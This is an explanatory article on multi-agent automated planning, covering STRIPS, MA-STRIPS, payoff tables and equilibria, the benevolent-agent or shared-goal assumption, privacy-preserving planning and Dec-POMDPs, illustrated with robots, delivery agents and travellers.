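# Planning for agents with different goals, and the limits of assuming that goals are shared

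## Planning problems, agents and goals

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the current state of the world, a list of available actions and a description of the desired result. It returns a plan, which in the simplest case is an ordered list of actions. Researchers developed much of the theory for a single robot with a single task, but many of the field's standard test problems involve several machines, such as rovers crossing Mars or a fleet of vehicles carrying packages. When there are several machines, there may also be several goals, and the planner then needs a rule for which ones count.

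### The classical planning problem

Work on planning with several agents still mostly uses a notation that goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program represents the world as a set of facts, such as "box B is at b". Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the robot can take it. It also has an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. Facts on neither list stay the same.

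That last convention saved a great deal of work. In Cordell Green's earlier system, the programmer had to write a separate rule for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as a rule that boxes stay where they are when the robot walks. The program might then have to prove at every step that a box had not moved. Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

Nilsson and Fikes work through a small case. The robot is at a, box B at b and box C at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The robot has two actions:

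- goto(x, y) requires the robot to be at x, and puts it at y.
- push(u, x, y) requires both the robot and the object u to be at x, and puts both at y.

A plan of three steps is enough:

| Step | Robot | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c |
| goto(a, c) | c | b | c |
| push(C, c, b) | b | b | b |
| push(B, b, k) | k | k | b |

The second step both moves C away from c and brings the robot to b, where B is. In Nilsson and Fikes's trace, the program at first leaves C's destination open and fills in b only when the next push requires the robot to be there.

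Crosby (2014), in *Multiagent Classical Planning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the modern definition. A classical planning problem is a tuple ⟨P, O, I, G⟩: P holds the possible facts, O the actions, I the facts true at the start and G the facts that must be true at the end. A state S is the set of facts true at some moment, and any fact missing from S counts as false. An action whose preconditions hold in S turns it into (S \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺, where eff⁻ is the delete list and eff⁺ the add list. A plan solves the problem if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains all of G. (Here a goal lists only facts that must hold, so "C is not at c" would need rewording as something like "c is empty".)

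Classical planning also simplifies problems by assuming that the planner knows the full initial state, that every action has exactly one result, and that a plan either reaches the goal or fails to. It assumes a static world, in which only the plan's actions change anything.

### What a second agent changes

An agent is anything in a planning model that chooses and carries out actions. The static-world assumption is harmless when there is only one agent. When there are two, neither can rely on it to predict what will happen, even if the outcome of each individual action is perfectly predictable.

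*Extending Classical Planning to the Multi-agent Case* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2007) gives the example of two robots, an electrician and a painter, in a room with one ladder. The electrician's goal is a new bulb and the painter's is a painted ceiling. Both need the ladder, but the painter also needs light, so it can paint only after the electrician has changed the bulb.

Suppose the electrician's plan is to take the ladder and change the bulb, while the painter's is to take the ladder and paint. These two-step plans can interleave in six ways. In three of them, the electrician takes the ladder first and changes the bulb but never puts the ladder back, so the painter fails. In the other three, the painter takes the ladder first but cannot paint in the dark, and the electrician cannot change the bulb without the ladder, so both robots fail. Adding "release the ladder" to the end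 of both plans gives twenty possible orders. If an action attempted at the wrong moment has no effect, both robots reach their goals in only one of these orders, in which the electrician finishes all three steps before the painter starts.

A joint plan sets out what every agent does and when. If the two robots agree on the joint plan just described, the uncertainty disappears. If each robot only writes its own list, it controls the order of its own steps but not how they fit with the other robot's steps.

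In the ladder room there is an order that suits everyone, but in a pair of delivery problems from Crosby's thesis, it matters whose goal the plan serves. Agents A and B stand at opposite ends of a row of five squares with a depot in the middle. A has to deliver parcel a and B parcel b, but each parcel lies on the other agent's side of the depot. An agent needs six actions to deliver its own parcel (four moves, a pick-up and a drop). If each delivers the other's parcel, which is nearer, it needs only four, so both gain from the swap.

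If both parcels are instead on A's side, the plan with the lowest total cost has A deliver both. But A then takes extra actions to deliver a parcel that does nothing for its own goal, and Crosby sees no reason for A to do so unless B pays. The facts, actions and costs do not determine which plan is correct. Somebody also has to decide whether the plan should serve A, B or both.

Even a planner that works for one agent alone has to consider what the others are after. Bowling, Jensen and Veloso (2002), in *A Formalization of Equilibria for Multiagent Planning*, set up a toy soccer field of four squares, on which agent A has the ball and agent B stands between A and the goal. A loses the ball if it runs into B. The rules and A's goal stay fixed throughout, and only the assumption about B varies:

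- If B moves at random, A should wait until B's wandering gives it a safe run. That plan never loses the ball, though the wait has no upper limit.
- If B is a teammate, A can wait for B to step aside and then score, three steps in all.
- If B wants A to score, but only through the southern goal square, waiting is a mistake, because both agents would then stand still for ever. A should go south and then west.
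- If B is an opponent, no plan guarantees a goal. A can dodge until the way looks clear, then run and hope to move first.

A plan that is perfect against one B is useless against another.

### Who plans, who acts, and for whom

Much confusion about multi-agent planning comes from failing to separate three questions: who computes the plan, who carries it out, and whose goals it serves. *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (De Weerdt and Clement, 2009) defines the subject as planning "by and for a group of agents", but the agents who make a plan may not be the ones it is for. The paper divides the work into five phases: allocating goals to agents, refining goals into subtasks, scheduling the subtasks, communicating to resolve conflicts, and executing the result. One agent or several may carry out each phase.

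They also list reasons for letting several agents make plans. The agents may represent real parties with their own interests and privacy concerns. A distributed system may already exist and cost too much to centralise. Local planners can react faster when something goes wrong, and solving smaller problems in parallel may take less time. Only the first reason involves different goals. The others would also apply to a group that agrees on everything, so the fact that several programs compute a plan is no evidence about whose goals the plan serves.

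*Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, a survey by Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), describes a case of this kind. Two transport agencies each have a truck and an area to work in, and a factory in the second area needs raw material from the first. One agency drives the material to a storage facility where the areas meet, and the other takes it on to the factory, which makes the product. Each of the three has information that the others cannot see, but all three have the same goal, the finished product. Real agencies would presumably be separate firms that expect payment, and the model does not account for that.

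Conversely, a single dispatcher could compute one plan for Crosby's two delivery agents, even though each has its own parcel to deliver. Such agents usually act on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Delivery robots have no stake in the parcels themselves, and their goals differ because the companies they act for have different customers.

| Case | Who computes the plan | Who carries it out | Whose goals it serves |
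|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing robot | The STRIPS program | The robot | Those of whoever set the task |
| Agencies and factory | All three together | All three | One common goal |
| Painter and electrician | Each for itself, unless they coordinate | Both | Each plan serves its own agent |
| Two delivery agents with a dispatcher | The dispatcher | Both agents | A's, B's or both, as the dispatcher decides |

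### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Once agents have separate goals, the best plan for one of them depends on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another in this way, has a compact notation for the problem. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one agent. A payoff table has a row for each plan of the first agent and a column for each plan of the second. Each cell holds two payoffs, the first agent's and then the second's. This one comes from Ben Larbi and colleagues:

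| | Agent 2 chooses p₂ | Agent 2 chooses q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses p₁** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses q₁** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are ranks, and only their order matters. A 4 means that the agent reaches its goal however the steps of the two plans interleave, and a 0 that it never does. A 3 means that some orders fail the agent but at least one order satisfies both. A 1 means that the agent succeeds in some orders, and only in those where the other fails. (The scale also has a 2, absent here, for cases where the order decides the agent's success and makes no difference to the other.)

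An agent's best response to another agent's plan is whichever of its own plans gives it the highest payoff against that plan. If agent 2 chooses p₂, agent 1 gets 3 from p₁ and 4 from q₁. If agent 2 chooses q₂, agent 1 gets 0 from p₁ and 1 from q₁. So q₁ is agent 1's best response in both cases. The table is symmetrical, so q₂ is agent 2's best response to either of agent 1's plans.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per agent, in which every plan is a best response to the others, so no agent can do better by changing only its own plan. The only equilibrium here is q₁ with q₂, which gives each agent a payoff of 1. Both agents prefer p₁ with p₂, which gives each of them 3, but either agent could then get 4 by switching alone, and if both switch, each gets 1. Stability against changes by one agent at a time therefore does not guarantee a good outcome.

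There can be more than one equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues describe two robots that must pass through the same narrow doorway, where a robot gets through only if the other is not trying at that moment. Either robot going first while the other waits is an equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Other tables have no equilibrium unless agents may pick their plans at random. If they may, every finite game has at least one, a result that John Nash published in 1951.

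Planning is much easier when agents have identical goals. Under Ben Larbi and colleagues' scoring, two agents with the same goal get equal scores in every cell, so any cell with the highest score is an equilibrium and a planner can just look for one.

Ben Larbi and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's goals and all the other's possible plans, which are needed to fill in the table. An agent's beliefs, unlike its knowledge, can be false, but it plans on them either way. A painter that wrongly believes the bulb is working will therefore take the ladder too early.

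### Two lines of work

Research on planning with several agents has followed two main lines. The first is planning for a team, which Crosby calls shared-goal planning. Torreño and colleagues restrict their survey to this kind, with agents "that are not self-interested" and that work towards a common goal. In the second, each agent has its own goals. The chapter *Multiagent Systems* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* starts from agents that each act to maximise their own utility, or payoff. *Multiagent Planning in the Presence of Multiple Goals* treats agents outside the planner's control as having specific goals, whereas a simpler model would treat their behaviour as chance. A self-interested agent acts only for its own goals, but it need not be hostile and may well cooperate when that serves those goals. According to Crosby, game theory entered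 research on multi-agent systems in 1985, but planning researchers were slow to adopt it. As late as 2002, Bowling and colleagues wrote that earlier definitions of a solution covered either a team with one goal or a single agent among others whose behaviour it could not predict.

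## What it means to assume that agents share a goal

Researchers who plan for a team can easily say whose goals count, because the team has only one goal. They worked on that assumption for years before anybody named it. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, a Stanford University technical report, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called it the benevolent agent assumption. They wrote that virtually all researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of how several programs can solve problems together, assumed agents with "identical or non-conflicting goals".

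The shared-goal assumption is that all agents have the same goal, or goals that do not conflict, and that they help one another. In the work that Rosenschein and Genesereth describe, agents always help by trading data and hypotheses and by carrying out the tasks that others request.

Rosenschein and Genesereth objected that real agents have desires of their own and will not necessarily help with information or actions. But such agents are not always in total conflict. The researchers imagined autonomous land vehicles from two battalions, or two NATO allies, that meet in a combat zone with different goals and still need to cooperate to some extent. Even vehicles from opposing armies might both gain by avoiding a fight for the moment. A model in which all agents share a goal cannot represent these meetings, so they proposed one in which agents with different goals can make binding deals.

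### Five claims in one assumption

The 1985 description combines several claims and leaves some of what it needs unstated. Written out, the assumption comes to five claims:

1. The agents have the same goal.
2. If their goals differ, the goals are at least compatible, meaning that some joint plan achieves all of them.
3. An agent that receives a request for help tries to carry it out.
4. Agents tell one another the truth.
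5. Every agent knows that all of this holds.

Any of these can be false while others are true. For example, the painter and the electrician who share a ladder have different goals, but one joint plan satisfies both. If no joint plan achieves every agent's goals, the agents have a goal conflict. If only particular plans clash, as when the painter takes the ladder too early, the problem is plan interference, and a different pair of plans can solve it.

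The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* applies a stricter standard, counting agents as fully cooperative only if they share a utility function, so that each outcome has the same value for all of them. Two couriers who both want a parcel delivered have the same goal in the STRIPS sense, but they don't meet this standard if each would rather the other did the driving. The textbook places most interactions between full cooperation and full competition. For example, two neighbouring shops may both want a clean and inviting street while they compete for customers.

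A planner can do a lot to coordinate agents whose goals are merely compatible. In *Communication and Interaction In Multi-Agent Planning*, first presented in 1983, Georgeff (1988) takes plans for single agents and makes them safe to run at the same time. His method finds critical regions, the stretches of a plan where another agent's actions could do harm, without listing every possible interleaving of the plans. It then inserts messages into the plans, and a supervisor program uses these messages to make agents wait for one another.

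In the ladder room, each robot's actions from taking the ladder to releasing it would form a critical region. Preventing the two regions from overlapping cuts the possible orders from twenty to two. A signal from the electrician that the light is working then rules out the order in which the painter goes first. Rosenschein and Genesereth discuss this paper and its successor, Georgeff's *A Theory of Action for MultiAgent Planning* (1984). They point out that his agents have separate goals that do not directly oppose one another, and that the agents cooperate only to keep out of each other's way. For example, neither robot would hold the ladder steady for the other.

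Compatible goals do not make agents helpful, although one definition suggests that they do. *Other Attributes of Agency* (1994), part of the online text of Wooldridge and Jennings's survey *Intelligent agents* (1995), defines benevolence as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that each "will therefore always try to do what is asked of it". The second part does not follow from the first. When both parcels in Crosby's delivery problem are on A's side, the two agents' goals are compatible, but A has no reason to deliver B's parcel unpaid.

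Even members of a team sometimes have to turn down a request because they are busy or lack the right equipment. The contract net, a protocol for sharing out tasks, allows for this. An agent with a task announces it, agents that are able and willing to do it send bids, and the first agent chooses among them. Payne's (2013) lecture slides on multi-agent systems, *Working Together*, include a demonstration with one contractor and five potential helpers. Three of them make offers, one always refuses, and one introduces itself and then never replies. The contractor would wait forever for that last reply without a time limit, so the program stops waiting after four seconds and accepts the lowest offer.

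Assuming that agents share a goal does not mean assuming that they are truthful. *Other Attributes of Agency* uses the term veracity for the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. An agent might lie to a teammate for the sake of their common goal. Suppose that two robots are searching a building for survivors, and one wrongly believes that the east wing is about to collapse. It might falsely report that it has already searched there, to keep its partner out. Honest agents can also pass on mistaken or distracting information. According to Rosenschein and Genesereth, Lesser and Corkill studied only groups with a common goal, and still saw a benefit in agents that treat one another's information with some scepticism.

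The need for mutual knowledge is the least obvious of the five claims. Rosenschein and Genesereth give this payoff table, in which both agents always receive the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 7 | 4 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 5 | 6 |

Both agents can see that 7 is the best result. But if agent 1 expects agent 2 to choose B, its own best response is B, because B gives 6 and A gives 4. Both agents choosing B is therefore an equilibrium, although each would prefer 7. To choose A with confidence, an agent needs a reason to expect the other to choose A too. Rosenschein and Genesereth criticise the game theorists Rapoport and Guyer for simply assuming that players will settle on the best cell in such a case. They wanted instead to derive that result from explicit assumptions about what each agent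 expects of the others.

If two cells tie for best, the agents can't settle on one even with perfect knowledge of each other's goals, because nothing favours one cell over the other. They have to communicate to break the tie. Rosenschein and Genesereth note that this communication can be very simple. The agents can identify themselves and follow a common rule, such as that the agent with the lowest name takes the lowest-ordered action.

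### Asking another robot for a block

*Multiple-Agent Planning Systems* (Konolige and Nilsson, 1980) describes an early planner whose design includes this assumption. The planner is for an agent that uses the plans of "other, similar, cooperative agents". Such an agent has to represent what the other agents believe and may do, as well as its own actions and the objects in the world.

In the example, robot A0 wants a block that robot A1 is holding. A0 makes the plan, but A1 must do some of the work, so the planner needs actions that let one agent influence another. One such action, tell, passes on a fact, and another, asktoachieve, passes on a goal. A third, achieve, is "spontaneous", meaning that A0 can count on A1 to carry it out unprompted once A1 has the goal.

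The plan has four steps. The table below gives a simplified version, with some details added for illustration. In this version, A1 has a faulty sensor and believes that its hand is empty, so A0 must first correct that belief.

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| tell(A0, A1, "A1 is holding the block") | A0 believes this | A1 believes it too |
| asktoachieve(A0, A1, "the block is on the table") | None | A1 has the goal that the block is on the table |
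| achieve(A1, "the block is on the table") | A1 has this goal and can work out how to reach it | The block is on the table |
| pickup(A0, block) | The block is on the table and A0's hand is empty | A0 is holding the block |

A0 can pick up the block only if the block is on the table, but the "None" beside asktoachieve means that A0 can ask A1 for anything at any time. The request always works, because the action adds the goal to A1's goals. A1 does not have to be free, have a reason to help, or be without other goals that the new one would disrupt. The shared-goal assumption is built into this effect, which in the planner is as certain as a box moving when it is pushed.

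The other actions also depend on assumptions. The effect of tell is that A1 believes what it hears, which assumes that A0 is honest and that A1 trusts it. The effect of achieve is that A1 acts on its goals and succeeds. A0 must also know all of this about A1 to include A1's step in its own plan.

These are sensible shortcuts for a cooperative pair of robots. Three variations, which are not in Konolige and Nilsson's paper, show what happens to the same four-step plan when A1 is a different kind of agent.

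First, suppose that A1 has its own goal of holding the block. The tell step works. The asktoachieve step adds the goal of having the block on the table but does not delete A1's old goal, so A1 now has two goals that cannot both be met. According to the action descriptions, the plan is still valid, since A1 has the new goal and knows how to reach it. In practice, A1 keeps holding the block, the achieve step fails, and A0 has nothing to pick up. Since both robots want to end up with the same block, this is a goal conflict, and no other joint plan would help. If A1 only needed the block for a minute, say to weigh it, this would be plan interference, and A0 could solve it by waiting.

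Now suppose that A1 has no use for the block and is happy to help, but does not believe what A0 tells it. The plan goes wrong at the tell step, though nobody would notice until the achieve step. A1 accepts the goal of getting the block onto the table, but still thinks its hand is empty. It therefore cannot work out that it only has to put the block down, and it may go off to look for the block elsewhere. The robots' goals agree and A0 told the truth, but the plan fails because A1 did not know it could rely on A0 to be truthful.

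In the last variation, A1 believes A0, agrees, and puts the block on the table, but picks it up again before A0 can reach it. The first three steps succeed, and the plan fails at pickup because the block is no longer on the table, as that step's precondition requires. A1 need not be hostile. It may have a standing instruction to keep the table clear. A1 did what A0 asked, but A0 didn't ask for the block to stay on the table. The planner also relied on the static-world assumption.

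### Two definitions of benevolence

Whether that last A1 counts as benevolent depends on the definition. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, distinguish two definitions in the literature. Rosenschein and Genesereth call agents benevolent if their goals are common or at least do not conflict. Researchers such as Castelfranchi, Conte, Jennings, Wooldridge, d'Inverno and Luck call an agent benevolent if it accepts every request for help. In Jennings and Campos's version, the agent deals with requests in the order they arrive.

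The A1 that picks the block up again is benevolent if benevolence means doing what other agents request, since it did as A0 asked. But it does not share A0's goal, because an agent that wanted A0 to have the block would have left it on the table. Conversely, an agent that fully shares the team's goal should refuse a request that would set the team back, for instance if it is in the middle of something more urgent. Under the same definition, that refusal would make it less than benevolent.

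Durfee and colleagues objected in 1987 to the name that Rosenschein and Genesereth had chosen. According to Mohamed and Huhns, Durfee's group thought that agents with common goals are really selfish, because they act only to further their own "interpretation" of those goals. The objection is partly about a word, but the difficulty is real, because two agents with the same written goal can still disagree about what would satisfy it.

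Neither definition explains why an agent helps. Goal adoption means taking on another agent's goal as one's own, and Castelfranchi distinguished three kinds. In terminal adoption, helping does not advance the helper's own goals. In instrumental adoption, the helper acts because helping serves a goal of its own. For example, a farmer who feeds chickens satisfies the chickens' goal, but does so to get food from them. In cooperative adoption, the helper takes on the goal because both agents share it.

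The asktoachieve action gives A1 the goal without recording any of these reasons, even though the reason affects how long the help will last. The farmer will probably stop feeding the chickens once they no longer provide food, and a team member has no reason to keep working on a goal the team has dropped. A planner that records only the adopted goal cannot predict either change.

Mohamed and Huhns propose a definition of benevolence that does not depend on requests. Their benevolent agent helps voluntarily, intends to benefit its society, expects no immediate reward, and neither gives up nor advances its own goal by helping. In their example, a mattress is lying in the road, and drivers can either steer round it or stop and move it. In their simulation, steering round the mattress takes 5 clock cycles by default and moving it takes 10. The driver who moves it therefore loses 5 cycles, and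 each later driver saves 5. Ignoring any queue that forms while the driver is stopped, the group saves time overall once two later drivers have passed. A driver who is rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital should not stop.

Mohamed and Huhns use this definition to answer the charge that benevolent agents are not autonomous. D'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge had argued that an agent that always attempts what others request has no autonomy. They thought it reasonable to assume benevolence in many systems built to solve a problem jointly, but not in most situations with several agents. Castelfranchi went further and called universally benevolent agents "neither autonomous nor rational". Mohamed and Huhns reply that the driver who moves the mattress decides to do so, since nobody has asked. That is true, but it defends a different kind of agent from A1 in Konolige and Nilsson's planner,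 which still cannot refuse.

Their reply on rationality is weaker. They argue that whatever benefits the society also benefits the helper in the long run, partly because its example may encourage others to help. But if the helper acts for that benefit, its help is instrumental in Castelfranchi's sense. And a driver who uses the road only once gains very little from helping.

### Rationality, obedience and coordination

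Three other properties are easy to confuse with having a shared goal. Each concerns something different, and an agent can have any of them without sharing anyone's goal:

| Property | What it requires | An agent that has it without sharing the other's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | The agent acts to achieve its own goals, as far as its beliefs allow | The A1 that wants the block and keeps it |
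| Obedience | The agent does what others ask | The A1 that puts the block down and picks it up again |
| Coordination | The agents' actions fit together | The electrician, who takes turns with the painter |

*Other Attributes of Agency* gives a self-described crude definition of rationality that does not limit what an agent's goals may be, so a rational agent can be a teammate, a rival or neither. Agents that share a goal can also pursue it badly.

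An obedient agent serves whoever gives the instruction, which works until two instructions conflict. If A0 asks A1 to put the block down and a third robot asks A1 to keep holding it, A1 cannot follow a rule of accepting every request. A1 could serve requests in order of arrival, but the outcome would then depend on who asked first, regardless of whose need is greater.

Agents can coordinate even if they are enemies, as the opposing vehicles do when they agree to avoid combat for now. Agents that want exactly the same thing can still fail to coordinate, as in the payoff table where each gets 6 instead of 7.

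### The case for the assumption

The usual argument for assuming a shared goal is that one designer builds all the agents and can therefore give them the same goal. On this argument, the only problem left is to coordinate them.

Payne writes that if "we" own the whole system, we can design the agents to help each other whenever asked, and "our best interest is their best interest". He adds that this simplifies the design task enormously. In *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee distinguishes wanting to work together (coherence) from knowing how to (competence). He explains that research on distributed problem solving typically assumes a fair degree of coherence and concentrates on competence.

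He gives several reasons for doing so. The designers may have built the agents to work together, self-interested agents may receive a payoff only if the group succeeds, or the system may penalise agents that don't cooperate. In the last two cases, the agents need not share a goal. A planner can treat them as a team as long as the rewards or penalties keep them cooperating, but a change in those incentives could end the cooperation even if the agents stay the same.

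Durfee's analysis of the Tower of Hanoi shows how much faster planning can be when agents share a goal. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. If the solution takes *n* moves and there are *b* options at each move, a plain search may have to consider bⁿ sequences. Splitting the puzzle into several layers of fixed-size subproblems makes the total work proportional to *n*. If separate agents then solve the subproblems in parallel, the time grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With subproblems of size 10, a 1,000-move solution would need just one more layer than a 100-move solution.

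Durfee lists seven conditions for this result, including subproblems of equal size, enough agents for all the smallest subproblems, and negligible time spent handing out the work. Willingness to do the work is not one of the conditions. The analysis assumes an unlimited supply of identical idle agents, and the planner assigns tasks to them at random. Having to persuade or pay the agents would add time and cost.

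The argument is sound for a closed system in which one designer controls every program and gives each agent the whole goal. But the conclusion that agents with one goal only need to coordinate depends on more than the first of the five claims. The designer must also ensure that the agents accept the right requests, report truthfully and know what to expect of one another. A designer who writes all the code can do that, but not just by giving every agent the same goal.

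Agents can come into conflict even when they have the same designer. Rosenschein and Genesereth describe robots building a space station. The robots share an ultimate goal but have different tasks, and unforeseen events, such as fuel running low or objects drifting off, can make these tasks conflict. Suppose there is only enough fuel left for one robot to fetch a panel or for another to finish a weld. No joint plan achieves both subgoals, so the robots' goals conflict at that level.

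The common goal can still resolve the conflict, because one of the two jobs is presumably more important to the station. A robot that has only its own subgoal cannot work out which. The designer must either give every robot the larger goal, with enough information to apply it, or provide another way to resolve disputes. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest that the robots negotiate. Their example is therefore an objection to assuming that agents with a common goal will never conflict, not to having a common goal.

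The problem is harder when agents represent different individuals or organisations. Payne treats this as the more general case and says that the benevolence assumption cannot then be made. In *Introduction to MAS*, slides for a university course, Heintz (2025) asks how to build agents that can cooperate, coordinate and negotiate with others whose interests they may not share, and presents this as a central design question of the field. Open systems are the obvious example, because agents from different owners can join them and no single designer controls all the programs.

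Agents built by a single designer can still have conflicting goals. Rosenschein and Genesereth mention an automated secretary that has to agree on a schedule with another secretary while representing its owner's wishes. Both secretaries could be copies of the same company's program. If one owner wants the meeting on Tuesday morning and the other wants that morning free, the copies have conflicting goals, and the company has no goal of its own that would decide between the owners.

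## How planning models record whose goal is whose

A planner that arranges a meeting for the two secretaries needs a problem description that includes what each owner wants. Many planning models can represent only one goal, so the designer has to combine the owners' wishes into a single goal before planning starts. Other models represent a separate goal for each agent, so the planner also needs a way to choose between plans that suit different agents.

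### One goal set for every agent

Most work on team planning uses MA-STRIPS, a version of STRIPS for several agents. Brafman and Domshlak, in *From One to Many*, a 2008 workshop paper, define an MA-STRIPS problem for k agents as a tuple:

Π = ⟨P, {A₁, …, Aₖ}, I, G⟩

P, I and G mean the same as in STRIPS, and there is still only one G. The only change is that each agent i has its own set of actions, Aᵢ.

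With one agent, the planning problem is ordinary STRIPS. With several, a planner can pool the agents' actions and solve the result as a STRIPS problem. Nissim and Brafman (2013), in *Distributed Heuristic Forward Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise count a plan as a solution if it solves the STRIPS problem that remains when one ignores which agent each action belongs to.

Brafman and Domshlak's example is a fleet of trucks delivering packages. Each truck is an agent with its own move, load and unload actions, and G lists where the packages must end up. The description does not record who sent a package or which truck's owner wants it delivered, so two trucks from rival firms are described the same way as two trucks from the same firm. For convenience, the planning algorithm adds a dummy agent with one action that produces the initial state and another that requires the goal state at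 the end, so the goal formally belongs to none of the trucks.

Dividing the actions among agents makes planning faster. A truck's location matters only to that truck, so it can plan its own route between loading and unloading, and it has to coordinate with others only over packages that they also handle. Brafman and Domshlak show that the extra work of planning for the group grows exponentially with only two quantities: a measure of how densely the agents' actions affect one another, and the largest number of coordination points that any one agent needs. If both stay fixed, adding agents increases the work only polynomially. The number of coordination points depends on what the goal is, but neither quantity depends on which agent wants it achieved, so two trucks that never handle the same package are easy to plan for whether their owners are partners or competitors.

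Torreño and colleagues give each agent a local view of the problem, with its own facts and actions, but deliberately leave out individual goals, so every agent's problem file contains the same goal. They note that their two transport agencies might well be competitors, since both are in the same business, but they treat this as a reason to let the agencies keep information private rather than to give them separate goals.

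Nissim and Brafman defend MA-STRIPS as a basis for more elaborate models. They point out that algorithms for self-interested agents often build on algorithms for cooperative teams, and that Brafman and Domshlak's method later became a method for planning games. This is a good reason to study the simple model first, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is right for agents with different goals.

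### Private facts and private goals

In privacy-preserving planning, agents make a joint plan without revealing everything about themselves. A fact can be private to an agent only if no other agent's actions involve it. *Partial Disclosure of Private Dependencies in Privacy Preserving Planning* (Lev Lehman, Shani and Stern, 2021) describes two Mars rovers that share cameras and other sensors. A rover's position and the sensors it is carrying are private, while the sensors at a base station and the condition of the target rock are public. Goals may also be public or private to one agent. A goal that a rover should finish at a particular base, for example, would be private because it concerns the rover's position.

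This seems to give each agent a goal of its own, but the agents still plan together to achieve the whole set. Beimel and Brafman (2018), in *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees*, keep all goals public and note that private goals can easily be turned into public ones. The drawback is that the other agents learn when an agent has achieved all its private goals. One way is to give agent 1 a last action that requires its private goals to be achieved and makes the public fact "agent 1 is finished" true. The shared goal then includes that fact, so a plan counts as a solution only if it achieves agent 1's private goals, even though the other agents never learn what they are.

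A private goal is kept secret from other agents, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with their goals. Some conflicting goals can't be private. If one robot wants a door to stay shut and another robot's route goes through it, the state of the door is a public fact because it appears in both robots' actions, so the first robot's goal is public too.

Agents often want privacy because their interests differ. Beimel and Brafman mention a producer that expects its suppliers to work for nobody else. If a supplier replaces its other customers' names with random strings, the producer can still work out that those customers exist. The supplier evidently wants something that the producer does not, but the problem description contains only the goal they share. Beimel and Brafman also assume that agents are "honest, but curious", meaning that they run the planning algorithm as specified but may collude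 to discover one another's secrets.

### A goal set for each agent

Hrnčíř and Rovatsos (2013), in *Applying Strategic Multiagent Planning to Real-World Travel Sharing Problems*, use a model that does record who wants what. They plan journeys for people who could save money by travelling together on British trains and coaches. Their tuple is:

Π = ⟨N, F, I, {Gᵢ}, {Aᵢ}, Ψ, {cᵢ}⟩

N is the set of agents, F the set of possible facts and I the initial state. Each agent i has a goal Gᵢ, a set of actions Aᵢ and a cost function cᵢ. The function Ψ determines which combinations of actions the agents can carry out at the same time. Because cᵢ depends on all the agents' actions, a traveller's fare can fall when somebody else takes the same train.

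The model then joins the individual goals, G₁ to Gₙ, back into a conjunction, and a plan is a solution only if it achieves all of them. This approach is common, and it is reasonable for these travellers because Hrnčíř and Rovatsos assume that vehicles have unlimited capacity, so nobody can stop anybody else from arriving. If two people needed the last seat on the last train, the conjunction would have no solution, and the planner would not find a journey for either person.

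The separate costs still matter when there are several solutions. Suppose two travellers would each pay 10 to travel alone. If the second makes a detour to join the first, the first pays 4 and the second 14. Both plans get everyone to their destinations, but the detour has the lower total, 18 against 20. A planner that minimises the total would choose the detour, although the second traveller would rather go alone. Hrnčíř and Rovatsos point out that centralised planners ignore individual preferences in this way. To avoid this, their method improves each traveller's plan in turn.

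Even when the conjunction of the agents' goals has a solution, the agents may have no reason to carry it out. In *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018), agents a and b each control a light switch. Agent a wants b's switch on, and agent b wants both switches on, so both goals are met only when both switches are on. Agent a has a cost of 5 for turning its switch on and 4 for turning it off, while agent b has a cost of 2 either way. Because agent a's goal depends only on b's switch, agent a turns its own switch off to reduce its cost by 1. Agent b turns its switch on, which achieves agent a's goal but not its own.

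A planner that used the conjunction of the agents' goals would have assigned agent *a* the extra cost of 1. *Planning Games*, by Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, drops the assumption that *a* would agree. In its extension of STRIPS, agents may need one another's help to achieve their goals, but each cooperates only if doing so increases its own net benefit.

### Rewards instead of goals

When actions have uncertain results, planners usually replace the goal with a reward, a number that depends on the state of the world and what the agents do. For example, the reward can be 1 for reaching the desired state and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to maximise the expected total reward.

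The standard model for a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It contains a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. Each agent receives its own observations, which may reveal only part of the state. But the model has a single reward function R(s, a), where s is the state and a is the combination of actions, so all the agents always receive the same reward.

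In a stochastic game, each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a), and in the standard version every agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent has its own observations as well as its own reward function. A Dec-POMDP is a partially observable stochastic game in which all the reward functions are identical.

A designer can force agents with different goals into a Dec-POMDP by adding up their rewards. Suppose one outcome is worth 5 to the first agent and nothing to the second, while another is worth 1 to the first and 4 to the second. Both outcomes then have a reward of 5, so the planner has no reason to prefer either, and nobody could recover each agent's reward from the total.

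All these models record which agent can do what. They differ in the rest:

| Model | Records which agent wants what? | Records which agent sees what? | May a solution leave a goal unachieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-STRIPS | No | No | No |
| Privacy-preserving MA-STRIPS | Only for private goals, if the version allows them | Yes | No |
| Hrnčíř and Rovatsos's model | Yes | No | No |
| Dec-POMDP | No | Yes | Yes, if that gives a higher total reward |
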